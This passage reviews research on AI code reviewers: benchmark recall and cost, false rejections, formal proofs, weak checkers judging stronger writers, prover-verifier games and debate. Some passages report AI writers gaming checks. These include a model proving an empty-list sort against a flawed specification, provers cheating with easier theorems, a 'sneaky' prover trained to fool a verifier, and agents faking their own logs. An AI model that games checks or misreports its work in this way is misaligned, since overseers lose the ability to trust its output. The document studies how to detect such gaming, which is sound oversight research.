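Researchers have tested model checkers on whole changes from working projects with real faults in them, which is closer to real review than checking single assertions. The most informative test so far is CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. It measures how often a review agent finds the human-confirmed fault in each of 1,800 changes.

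### Building the tasks

Of the 1,800 tasks, 1,000 come from 98 popular open-source projects on GitHub. In half of these, a human reviewer pointed out the fault and the code's author dealt with it before the change merged. Yang and colleagues found these cases by collecting about 1.4 million review threads, removing those that bots wrote or code authors rejected, and sampling from each project. A language model then discarded comments about style, naming and other things that weren't bugs.

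In the other half, reviewers missed the fault. Somebody reported it after the merge, and a later pull request fixed it. To find where the fault came from, the researchers looked for the change that had last edited the lines altered by the fix. This method can pick out the wrong change, because the last edit may only have tidied the line, so they had Claude Opus 4.8 check each match. They used the same process to build the remaining 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company.

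The researchers inspected 40 randomly chosen faults and judged 37 to be real and detectable. A few tasks are therefore probably impossible, so even a perfect reviewer might score only a little over 90%.

For each task, the agent gets a copy of the project as it stood at the time, with all later history deleted, along with the change, its title and its description. Nobody tells the agent that there is a fault. It can read files and run commands, and it writes a review with its findings ranked by severity. A panel of three language models then votes on whether each finding matches the known fault. The panel agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own labels on 40 reviews.

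CRBugBench mainly measures recall within the first five comments and doesn't measure precision. If a review contains the known fault and four other comments, nobody checks whether those four are right, so an agent can raise its score by making more comments.

### Recall and price

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the GitHub faults within five comments, averaged over the two kinds of fault. The table shows eight of the ten models that Yang and colleagues tested.

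| Model | Faults that human reviewers caught | Faults that human reviewers missed | Average | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.7% | 45.2% | 55.0% | $1.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |
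| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 44.1% | $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | $0.24 |

Every model did worse on the faults that human reviewers had missed before the code was merged. Opus 5 still found almost two-thirds of them, which is the best sign in the study that a checker can add something to human review. But these projects are public, so a model may have seen the later fix during training.

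Recall rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7% of the faults, and Opus 5 found 24 points more five months later.

Size made little difference within one generation. GPT-5.6 Luna is smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol and costs about a third as much, but their scores differ by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. Luna also scored higher than Opus 4.6, a large model from earlier in the year. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse, but they are older as well as small, and Haiku ran without extended reasoning, so their scores don't isolate the effect of size.

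The 16-point gap between Luna and Opus 5 is too large to dismiss. Over 1,000 of these tasks, Opus 5 would find about 160 more faults than Luna and cost about $2,350 more, or about $15 for each extra fault. In practice, most changes have no serious fault. If one change in five had one, finding each extra fault would cost about $73, which is still cheap compared with a developer spending an afternoon on a bug report.

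The model's price matters less than the time people spend checking its comments. Opus 5 made about 6.3 comments per review and Luna about 3.1. If each comment takes ten minutes to check, a person would spend about half an hour longer on each Opus 5 review. Some of the extra comments may be worth the time, but CRBugBench can't show how many.

The advantage of Opus 5 also shrinks as the report gets shorter:

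| Comments the person reads | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 42.3% | 36.8% | 5.5 points |
| First three | 63.3% | 52.5% | 10.8 points |
| First five | 71.9% | 55.9% | 16.0 points |

A team that wants only the most important problem would therefore gain less from the larger model. With either model, it would miss more than half of the known faults.

### Useful comments and found faults

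A model's size may affect the quality of its comments more than the share of faults it finds. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on 174 changes that had introduced known faults. When the models could critique and revise their own reviews, GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of the faults and the larger GPT-5.2 found 33.0%. But a smaller share of GPT-5 mini's comments were useful, by 17 percentage points. The exact gap is uncertain because other language models judged usefulness, and even expert developers often disagreed about it.

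A checker can also make useful comments and still miss the important fault. In the same test, Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known faults. A team that judged it by how sensible its comments seemed would have greatly overestimated how many faults it found.

### More reasoning and more agents

A team can pay for more reasoning from a small model instead of buying a larger one. When Yang and colleagues raised Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, recall rose from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. OpenAI saw a similar pattern when it cut its own reviewer's token budget.

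Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, found that extra reasoning could make up for a model's smaller size in a related task, searching whole repositories for bugs. Luna at very high effort found 17.3% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, for $131. Sol at medium effort found 16.9%, for $678. Sol found 20.8% at high effort, but that cost $1,185.

Several companies divide a review among subagents or combine several reviews. Yang and colleagues tried such arrangements with GPT-5.6 Sol:

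| Arrangement | Faults that human reviewers caught | Faults that human reviewers missed | Average | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, standard prompt | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| One agent, asked to be more comprehensive | 71.3% | 54.0% | 62.7% | $1.59 |
| Second agent improves the review | 67.1% | 52.0% | 59.6% | $3.62 |
| Coordinator with subagents | 61.9% | 55.0% | 58.5% | $6.44 |
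| Three reviews combined, same model | 68.0% | 53.6% | 60.8% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews combined, different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | 59.8% | $6.24 |
| Five reviews combined, same model | 70.4% | 53.6% | 62.0% | $9.77 |

Subagents lowered recall by 3.7 points on the faults that human reviewers had caught and raised it by 6 points on the faults they had missed. On average, recall rose by about one point, at more than three times the cost. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that faults caught in review tend to be visible in the changed lines, where dividing the work mostly adds chances to lose a finding, while finding the faults that escape review requires searching other files.

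Asking one agent to be more comprehensive worked better than any of the teams. It matched five combined reviews at about a sixth of the cost. The standard prompt limits the agent to important findings, so Sol had apparently been leaving out some real faults. The person now has more to read, since Sol's average rose from 3.1 to 4.6 comments per review.

These results may not apply to every pipeline, because the coordinator in this experiment chose its own directions to explore, whereas Cloudflare and Anthropic give their reviewers fixed specialities. The benefit of a prompt also depends on the model. Opus 5 already reported a lot and gained nothing from the comprehensive prompt. When the researchers ran Opus 5 in Claude Code, it started an average of nine subagents per review without being told to, and the cost rose sharply.

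### Large changes and distant faults

Like people, model checkers have more trouble with larger changes. Yang and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of a change's size from those of other features, such as its type. The odds of finding the fault fell by about 41% when a change was one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale), which would lower a 60% chance to about 47%. The median GitHub change in the benchmark had 189 changed lines, so checkers would probably do worse on changes of several thousand.

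The fault's location mattered even more. The odds of finding a fault were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff alone. An agent with a 50% chance of finding a fault that required looking elsewhere would have about a 72% chance of finding one visible in the diff. Bug fixes were also harder to review than new features, perhaps because the agent concentrated on whether the fix worked and paid less attention to what it broke.

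On the company's private code, recall was lower by as much as 25.5%, which apparently means percentage points. Only 22.8% of the faults there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% on GitHub, but that difference explained just a fifth of the gap in recall. The private repositories also averaged more than 100,000 source files each, and their code relied more on company-specific knowledge. The models had certainly not seen this code in training, but they may have seen the public projects. A company with a large private codebase should therefore expect less than the headline 71.9%.

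### The right file and the wrong fault

Agents rarely missed a fault because they failed to open the right file. Across the six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews, commented on it in 80.2%, and identified the fault in 56.2%. In 24.0% of reviews, then, they commented on the faulty file but reported something other than the fault, and in 15.4% they opened the file but reported nothing there.

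A different team, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), saw the same problem with newer models in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* Their benchmark, SecPRBench, has 265 changes that introduced real security flaws into nine projects, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. In 68% of the cases where the agent missed the flaw, it commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. Such a comment sends a person to roughly the right place, but they may check the claim, see that it is wrong and move on.

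In CRBugBench, models made some of their mistakes by accepting what the code's author had written. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the author explained what a condition was supposed to do in both the pull request description and a code comment. The condition did something else, and every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

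Running the code would probably have exposed some of these faults, but agents ran it in only about 8% of their steps. They spent most of their time reading and searching. When Opus 5 reviewed a change to yt-dlp, a video downloader, it tried the new code on archived web pages and reported that the code found the livestream's identifier on only two of nine. Other models missed that fault. Opus 5 also worked longer. Half of its reviews ran past 35 steps, while half of Sol's had ended by step 17. Persistence may therefore explain part of the difference between models, and a team can influence it with effort settings and instructions.

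### What "82.1% together" means

Yang and colleagues also report that people and agents together could catch 82.1% of the faults. That figure follows from how they built the benchmark, and no person in the study worked with an agent.

The researchers chose the GitHub tasks so that human reviewers had caught the fault in half of them and missed it in the other half. People therefore score 50% by design. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the faults that people had missed, so people and Opus 5 together caught (100 + 64.2) / 2 = 82.1%.

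The answer depends on the mixture of tasks. If four-fifths of the faults had come from human review comments, the same calculation would give 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 64.2, or about 93%, even though nobody had got better at reviewing. The researchers did come across similar numbers of both kinds while collecting faults, but neither kind includes faults that nobody has found. The calculation also assumes that people would still catch everything they caught before if an agent had already commented on the change.

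The 64.2% figure is more useful than the 82.1% figure. It is an estimate of the share of faults a good checker would have caught, among those that human reviewers missed and someone later noticed.

### How often models reject correct code

Every change in CRBugBench contains a fault, so researchers can't use it to measure how often a checker flags correct code. That requires programs known to be correct, which are surprisingly hard to find.

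In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models in March on more than 700 short programming exercises, mostly from the HumanEval and MBPP collections. Each exercise had a correct program and a buggy one. A model was given the task description and one of the programs, and had to say, without running the program, whether it met the description.

The models rejected many of the correct programs, and usually rejected more when they also had to explain the decision and propose a fix. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 73.2%. In nearly half of all false rejections, the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an input that would show the fault. In another 14%, the reason was a requirement that wasn't in the description.

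These models are now old, and some of the programs labelled correct were wrong. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study in November with six newer models, most of them small, and checked the labels. The tests supplied for MBPP defined the right checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed. The collection's 533 pairs also covered only 91 different exercises, so one bad label could count several times.

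Better tests didn't find every bad label. One exercise asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For the input 7, the program labeled correct returned 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. This program passed the first audit. Farrag eventually found 79 defective programs that had passed it. A model that correctly rejected one of them could have been marked as raising a false alarm.

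The share of correct programs that models rejected fell a long way between the original study and the final labels:

| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, labels checked with better tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, disputed labels checked against the task descriptions | 3.7% | 5.9% |

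The first drop came from the change of models and from differences in how the two studies ran them, which Farrag couldn't separate. The later drops came mainly from the labels, though the third row also includes Java programs. The figure in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for hidden defects mostly in programs that a model had rejected. Asking for an explanation and a fix still produced more false alarms, but with the best labels the increase was about two points, compared with 19 in the original study.

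That trade-off seems reasonable. The newer models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt. When they correctly rejected one, their proposed fix passed the exercise's tests 93.1% of the time. Suppose a team submits 100 programs like these, 10 of them buggy. A checker that gives reasons would reject about 9.9 of the buggy programs and 5.3 of the good ones. About a third of its alarms would be false, but each would come with a reason that someone could test. The fixes still need testing, because 28.9% of those that models proposed for programs still considered correct broke the program or didn't run.

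### Model size, prompts and false alarms

Models of different sizes may differ more in their false alarms than in the faults they miss. In Farrag's study, Claude Haiku 5.5 with the explain-and-fix prompt rejected 18.6% of the programs labelled correct, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. Qwen's small and large models showed a similar but narrower gap. These figures use labels from the first audit, so some of the extra programs Haiku rejected were probably defective.

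Newer small models can also do better than older large ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing hardware designs written in Verilog, using 114 pairs of correct and buggy designs. Eleven of the models missed no more than 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct designs wrongly rejected ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. Haiku 5.5 had the lowest rate, while the older and larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11.4%. Comparing these models only by the bugs they caught would have hidden most of the difference in how well they reviewed designs.

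Mahmud's results also suggest why explanations did harm in the earlier study. Jin and Chen asked for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that comes second can't inform the verdict. In 15 cases, models gave a verdict on a hardware design, worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. For three weaker models, putting the explanation first raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Also telling them to trace the design step by step raised it further, but that instruction didn't help when the verdict came first. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length before answering.

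Tests with planted faults probably make checkers look better than they are. On 42 designs, the 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 that a program had planted, for example by swapping an operator. The real bugs were in code that a language model had written, where all the lines around the fault looked plausible.

### Newer models and larger programs

Several newer models have come out since Yang and colleagues ran their tests, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 models. If recall has kept rising as it did in the first half of 2026, CRBugBench's figures already understate how many faults the best current checkers catch. On SecPRBench, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each found about three-quarters of the security flaws, but the weakest of the eight models found only 32.5%. The 33% for Haiku 4.5 is a poor guide to how Haiku 5.5 would perform, and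 nobody has yet reported testing Haiku 5.5 on CRBugBench.

Newer models still raise false alarms. Farrag gave 300 of the HumanEval programs to a coding agent that used GPT-6.2 Astra and could run code. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs, but it also rejected 26 (18.2%) of the 143 that had passed the first audit. The agent ran commands on 171 of the programs, but in 168 of those cases it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. This can show that the correction works, but not that the original was broken.

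Checking code is also easier in short exercises than in real projects. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models whether finished work on requests from real Python projects was correct. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Mistakes in agent-written code are often hard to see because agents usually stop only when their own tests pass, so the remaining mistakes are ones those tests missed.

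The 53% and the 71.9% for Opus 5 are compatible because they measure different tasks. On CRBugBench, an agent can list five suspected faults and get full credit if one is right. A verdict has to be right about the whole change, including when it has no faults. A checker can therefore be good at showing a person where to look but a poor choice for approving or blocking changes by itself.

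## What a weaker checker needs in order to judge a stronger writer

People can often check an answer that they couldn't have found themselves. Suppose a program reports that 8,633 is not a prime number. Confirming this from scratch takes a search for factors, but if the program also supplies the factors 89 and 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer without trusting the program. A weak checker can judge a much stronger writer if somebody reduces the question to a step the checker can carry out reliably, like this multiplication.

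### Trusting a small check

Computer scientists have used this idea for decades, and Guo and colleagues place their study of weak reviewers in the same tradition. In the 1990s, Blum and Kannan explained in their work on program checking why checking an answer can take less work than computing it. A *certifying algorithm* supplies each answer with a witness, which is evidence for checking it, such as the factors of 8,633. Necula and Lee developed *proof-carrying code* in the same decade. In their approach, an untrusted program comes with a formal proof that it obeys certain rules, such as never touching another program's memory, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The computer's owner has to trust the proof checker, which can be small even when the proof is enormous, but doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the program.

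Experts used to spend a lot of time writing such proofs, and language models can now do much of that work. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code proved the correctness of one stage of a compiler called CertiCoq, while people guided it and reviewed the proofs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents running mainly on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the code and proofs, and nobody reviewed either. The team accepted them only if they had passed a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof) or a verified checker. A person still reviewed the specifications, the formal statements of what the code must do.

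### A proof of the wrong thing

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. In one task from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a model had to write a function that sorts a list and removes repeats, and prove it correct. The model wrote a function that always returns an empty list, and the proof checker accepted it.

The specification required the result to be in order. It also required that a number be in the result exactly when it was in the original list and appeared in the result once. An empty result met the second requirement because both sides of "exactly when" were false for every number. The specification also let a function drop some numbers and keep others. For the list `[5, 3, 5]`, it accepted the correct result, `[3, 5]`, but also `[3]`, `[5]` and `[]`. Moving "no number appears twice" into a separate condition would have fixed this.

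A writer could also cheat by proving an easier theorem than the one it was given. A tool called Comparator guards against this for proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes how the tool confirms that the submitted theorem matches a trusted statement, restricts the assumptions the proof may use, and checks the proof. Comparator wouldn't have stopped the empty list, because the trusted statement was itself wrong in that case.

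A verifier can accept nearly all of a model's programs without checking that their answers are right. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a set of short exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. But 94.7% of the accepted programs made no formal statement about what the result should be, so Dafny had checked things like whether the program stops, not whether its answers were right. Only 1.9% tied the proof to a definition in a separate specification. The model was following an example in its prompt that also made no formal statement about the result, so these figures don't measure what the model can do.

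Vempaty and colleagues also built a pipeline that rejects any program without this tie. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests. In their example of how this can happen, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A function that always returns 0 therefore passes, although the right answer for `[5, 3, 7]` is 7.

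### Formal specifications for real software

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real requests from open-source Python projects. One request concerned Matplotlib, a plotting library that was cutting off part of a histogram. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's limits and each of the four limits to touch a point. Without the second requirement, an absurdly large plot would satisfy the specification.

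They then tested Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of its patches that passed every hidden test still had a counterexample, an input on which the patch was wrong. A correct formal specification raised the share of requests the agent resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour, as the sorting specification did.

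The ten-point gain shows how valuable a correct specification is, but a team reviewing new work couldn't easily get one. Ma and colleagues' pipeline had access to the correct patch and the official tests while it wrote the specifications. Its proofs also cover a translation of the changed code, and they rely on assumptions about the existing functions that the code calls. The pipeline tests those assumptions by running the real functions on many inputs, so part of the guarantee rests on testing.

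Ma and colleagues accept that no proof can guarantee that a specification matches what someone meant in ordinary language. A person has to judge that, which may be no easier than reviewing code. The assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were small specifications, and programmers recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones. It therefore makes sense to test a specification as well as read it, by checking whether it rejects wrong answers. Trying `[]` as the answer for `[5, 3, 5]` would have revealed the fault in the sorting task.

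Asking a model to write the specification after it has seen the code is risky. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that when a model's specification let faulty code through, the model had more often matched the specification to the fault than written one that was too weak.

### Correct programs that resist proof

A proof can fail even when the program is correct. Suppose a function loops through an array to find its largest number. The program runs without a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass, such as "`best` is the largest number read so far", but someone has to supply one to prove the program correct. The proof must also show that the loop never reads past the end of the array. A recursive version that compares the first number in a list with the largest of the rest has no array positions to check, and its steps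 match the definition of a maximum, so the proof can follow the same steps.

*Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) measured how much such choices matter. For each of 73 programming tasks, a model wrote four versions, using either arrays or lists and either loops or recursion. The verification tool Why3 proved 96 of the 292 programs at the first attempt and 154 after two rounds of repairs to the proofs. At least one version was proved for 49 tasks, while the most successful kind of program was proved for 44.

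Trying all four kinds therefore gained five tasks, which is modest for four times the code. But the results mean that a failed proof is weak evidence of a fault, and that a team can make checking easier by choosing how the writer writes the code. The earlier caution applies here too, because Yu and Martins tested their specifications against only a few examples of each task.

### Six weak reviewers and 411 attempts

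Most pull requests have no formal specification, so a checker has to rely on other evidence. Guo and colleagues compared several kinds. They collected 411 *traces*, each a record of a coding agent's attempt at a task, and used each project's official tests to establish whether the attempt had succeeded. A reviewing model, which couldn't run anything itself, read the evidence and chose to accept the patch, reject it or say it was uncertain.

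The main set contained 154 attempts by GPT-5.4. Of these, 101 were defective, and in 76 the agent had left something out, as it did with the Django guard. Another 59 attempts came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the other 198, the agent had either produced a correct patch or changed nothing, so these attempts mainly tested whether reviewers accept good work.

The six reviewers ranged from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1. In a preliminary set of 32 attempts, nine patches had real omissions, and Llama accepted all nine when it saw only the patch. Reviewers still missed omissions when they saw the agent's full trace, and one mid-sized model caught only 17% of omissions.

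Guo and colleagues then organised the evidence with software that listed the requirements, the changed code and any work that might be missing. The software did not check whether the work was missing. On the preliminary set, GPT-4.1 now caught 91% of the defective patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. The lists contained many possible reasons to reject a patch, even a correct one. For example, the software issued a warning about one correct patch to a PHP project because it edited a test file, which a careful author would do.

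The lists are appealing because even a small model can use a correct hint. In a controlled experiment, researchers deleted a piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches. Telling the reviewer what was missing raised Llama's catch rate from 7% to 100%. However, the results on real patches suggest that it accepts a wrong hint almost as readily as a correct one.

### When the reviewer knows the test results

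Finally, the researchers gave the reviewers the results of the official tests. They chose the format for each reviewer on the preliminary set and then used the other 122 GPT-5.4 attempts, 90 of them defective, for the comparison:

| Reviewer | Faults caught, unchecked evidence | Good patches rejected, unchecked evidence | Faults caught, official results | Good patches rejected, official results |
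|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Five of the six reviewers improved on both measures, and two made no mistakes. But the official tests also determined which answers counted as correct, so the reviewers in effect had the answer key, which is why Guo and colleagues present the result as an upper bound. It shows that a weak model can usually follow a decisive check, though Qwen-2.5-72B still rejected nearly half of the acceptable patches after being told that their tests had passed. On another set, Llama rejected a correct patch, saying that the tests had failed, but cited the line that reported a pass. Guo and colleagues sensibly conclude that when a check settles the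 matter, ordinary software should act on the result without a small model reading it first.

Model size didn't consistently predict performance. With unchecked evidence, the 235-billion-parameter model caught the fewest faults but also rejected the fewest good patches. Every reviewer's rates of catching faults and rejecting good patches were within 10 points of each other, so the models hardly differed in how well they told good patches from bad. They differed mainly in how readily they rejected patches. The models also came from different companies and years, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

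### Automatic checks in place of official tests

A team reviewing a new change doesn't have official tests for it. Guo and colleagues therefore built a pipeline that produces its own checks:

1. If the agent changed no code, the pipeline rejects the attempt.
2. If the patch causes an error that automatic code analysis can detect, the pipeline rejects it.
3. A model writes a test for the requested behaviour. The pipeline keeps the test only if it fails on the old code because that behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the patched code, rejects the patch if the test fails and accepts it if the test passes.
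4. Llama-3.1-8B reviews whatever is left, and may say it is uncertain.

The pipeline caught 76% of the defective GPT-5.4 patches and 80% of the defective Gemini patches, but it also rejected 66% and 67% of the acceptable ones, respectively. If a team received 100 pull requests, 20 of them faulty, the pipeline would reject about 15 of the faulty ones and 53 of the good ones at the GPT-5.4 rates. So 22% of its rejections would be correct, compared with 20% if the team rejected pull requests at random.

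The first three steps settled 36 of the 121 GPT-5.4 attempts. The other 85 went to Llama, the last step, which made 19 of the 21 false rejections. A more capable reviewer that could run code might do much better at that step, but Guo and colleagues didn't try one.

The generated tests weren't very informative either. When one failed on the patched code, the patch was defective 82% of the time. Patches that passed were correct 30% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 26% of all patches that were acceptable. In one Django task, the generated test covered only some of the required behaviour, so it passed a patch that the official tests rejected. Other tests checked for things that even the correct patch didn't do.

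Guo and colleagues call a disputed requirement *groundable* if the reviewer has an independent check that can settle it. Their results suggest that a weak checker judges groundable requirements well and others badly, and that producing reliable checks is now the harder part of the job.

### What the checker has to see

A checker can't notice that an answer conflicts with something it hasn't seen. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), somebody asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant looked up three passages and replied that they didn't give the cost. A model judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. Once the judge had the passages too, it pointed out that the first one gave a price range.

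One study compared three judges, the most expensive costing 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a task of checking claims against a source, the judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it, where guessing scores 50%. Even the worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it. In a test on flawed answers, the judge kept 98% of its recall when given only the most relevant 11% of the source, while mixing the source in with ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points.

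A poorly informed judge can also do harm if the writer acts on its comments. In one experiment, when a model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. Revising without feedback instead raised the share to 87%, and revising with an accurate list of the failures raised it to 90%. This matters for arrangements like Martin's, in which the writer fixes whatever the reviewing models report. If a reviewer sees the diff but not the ticket, the writer might change code that was already right.

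These tasks were about text, and most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues made in advance failed. The measurements are still a useful guide, but the relevant tenth is harder to pick out in a large codebase, where a change may break a function in a file that the diff doesn't refer to.

A checker also needs to consider where its evidence comes from. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which a coding agent writes checks for other agents' work, treats an agent's own log as the easiest evidence to fake. An agent can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the booking database will show the difference. Veritas therefore starts by listing the evidence that will be available and bases every check on something in that list. If nothing in the list could settle a requirement, the system marks the requirement as unchecked. A condensed report could also list unchecked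 requirements, so that a person knows which parts of a change nobody has tested.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also keeps the evidence for each verdict, including any input that makes the program fail, so someone can rerun it. On 445 records of agents at work, it judged success more accurately than the best method that only gives scores.

### Training a writer to be checkable

Another approach is to train the writer to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems. *Legibility* here means how easily a weaker model or a person can tell whether a solution is correct.

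In one study, researchers trained a model only to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to score solutions, using problems with known answers.
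2. The prover receives one of two roles. As the *helpful* prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As the *sneaky* prover, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The researchers train the verifier again, with the prover's new solutions added to its examples, so that it learns to see through the latest tricks.
4. The prover trains against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats.

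A prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for its solution is above the average. If a solution scores 0.8 above average, a helpful prover gets 0.8 if the solution is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong, and a sneaky prover gets the reverse. Any solution that scores below average gets −1, even if its correctness matches the prover's role. A helpful prover therefore isn't rewarded for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow.

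The game has two goals. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover solves the problems correctly and the verifier accepts its solutions. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution a sneaky prover can produce. In code review, an unsound checker misses faults, and one that rejects correct work falls short of completeness.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. The benefit carried over to people with limited time, who could judge the final helpful prover's solutions about as well as those from before training, although it now solved far more problems. However, the helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a gap known as the *legibility tax*. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues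 call potentially flawed.

The verifier had to be the right size. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of such a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases. Still, this is one of the few results in which a smaller checker had an advantage other than cost.

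### From school mathematics to code

A code change is harder to check than a school mathematics problem, which has one known answer and a solution that fits on a page. The change can be wrong because of something it doesn't show, and there is often no answer key to train on. Clear writing isn't enough for a weaker checker either, because, as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, an explanation can be coherent at every step and still skip reasoning that only a strong model could fill in.

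*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. Accuracy didn't fall, but the work again used school mathematics and left tests with people for later. Such a translator would be a natural way to produce condensed reports, provided it didn't silently correct the solver's mistakes.

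Related work on code has mostly improved the checking. *ATGen* (2025) trains a model to write tests by giving it programs whose bugs its current tests miss, so the bugs become subtler as the tests improve. *AdverMCTS* (2026) sets an attacker against the writer while the code is still being written, and the attacker looks for inputs on which candidate programs behave differently. Both methods produce something a weak checker can run. Neither makes the code itself easier for a person to judge, which the prover-verifier game achieved for mathematics.

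### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposing answers in front of a person, who decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. The hope is that the opponent will find a weak point in a false claim, and that the judge will need to examine only that point. In the Django guard example, the opponent would only have had to mention the integer 1.

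"AI safety via debate" supports its proposal with a comparison from the theory of computation. Without a debate, a judge who can do only quick checks can judge answers that come with a short proof, a class of problems called NP. For example, the factors of 8,633 prove that it isn't prime. With perfect players, debate lets the same judge decide problems in a class called PSPACE, which is believed to be much larger. It includes questions like whether a player can force a win in certain games. There are too many possible games to check them all, but an opponent can pick a line of play in which the supposed winning strategy fails. In a first experiment, two agents competed to convince a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

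Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. They also tested *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
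| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

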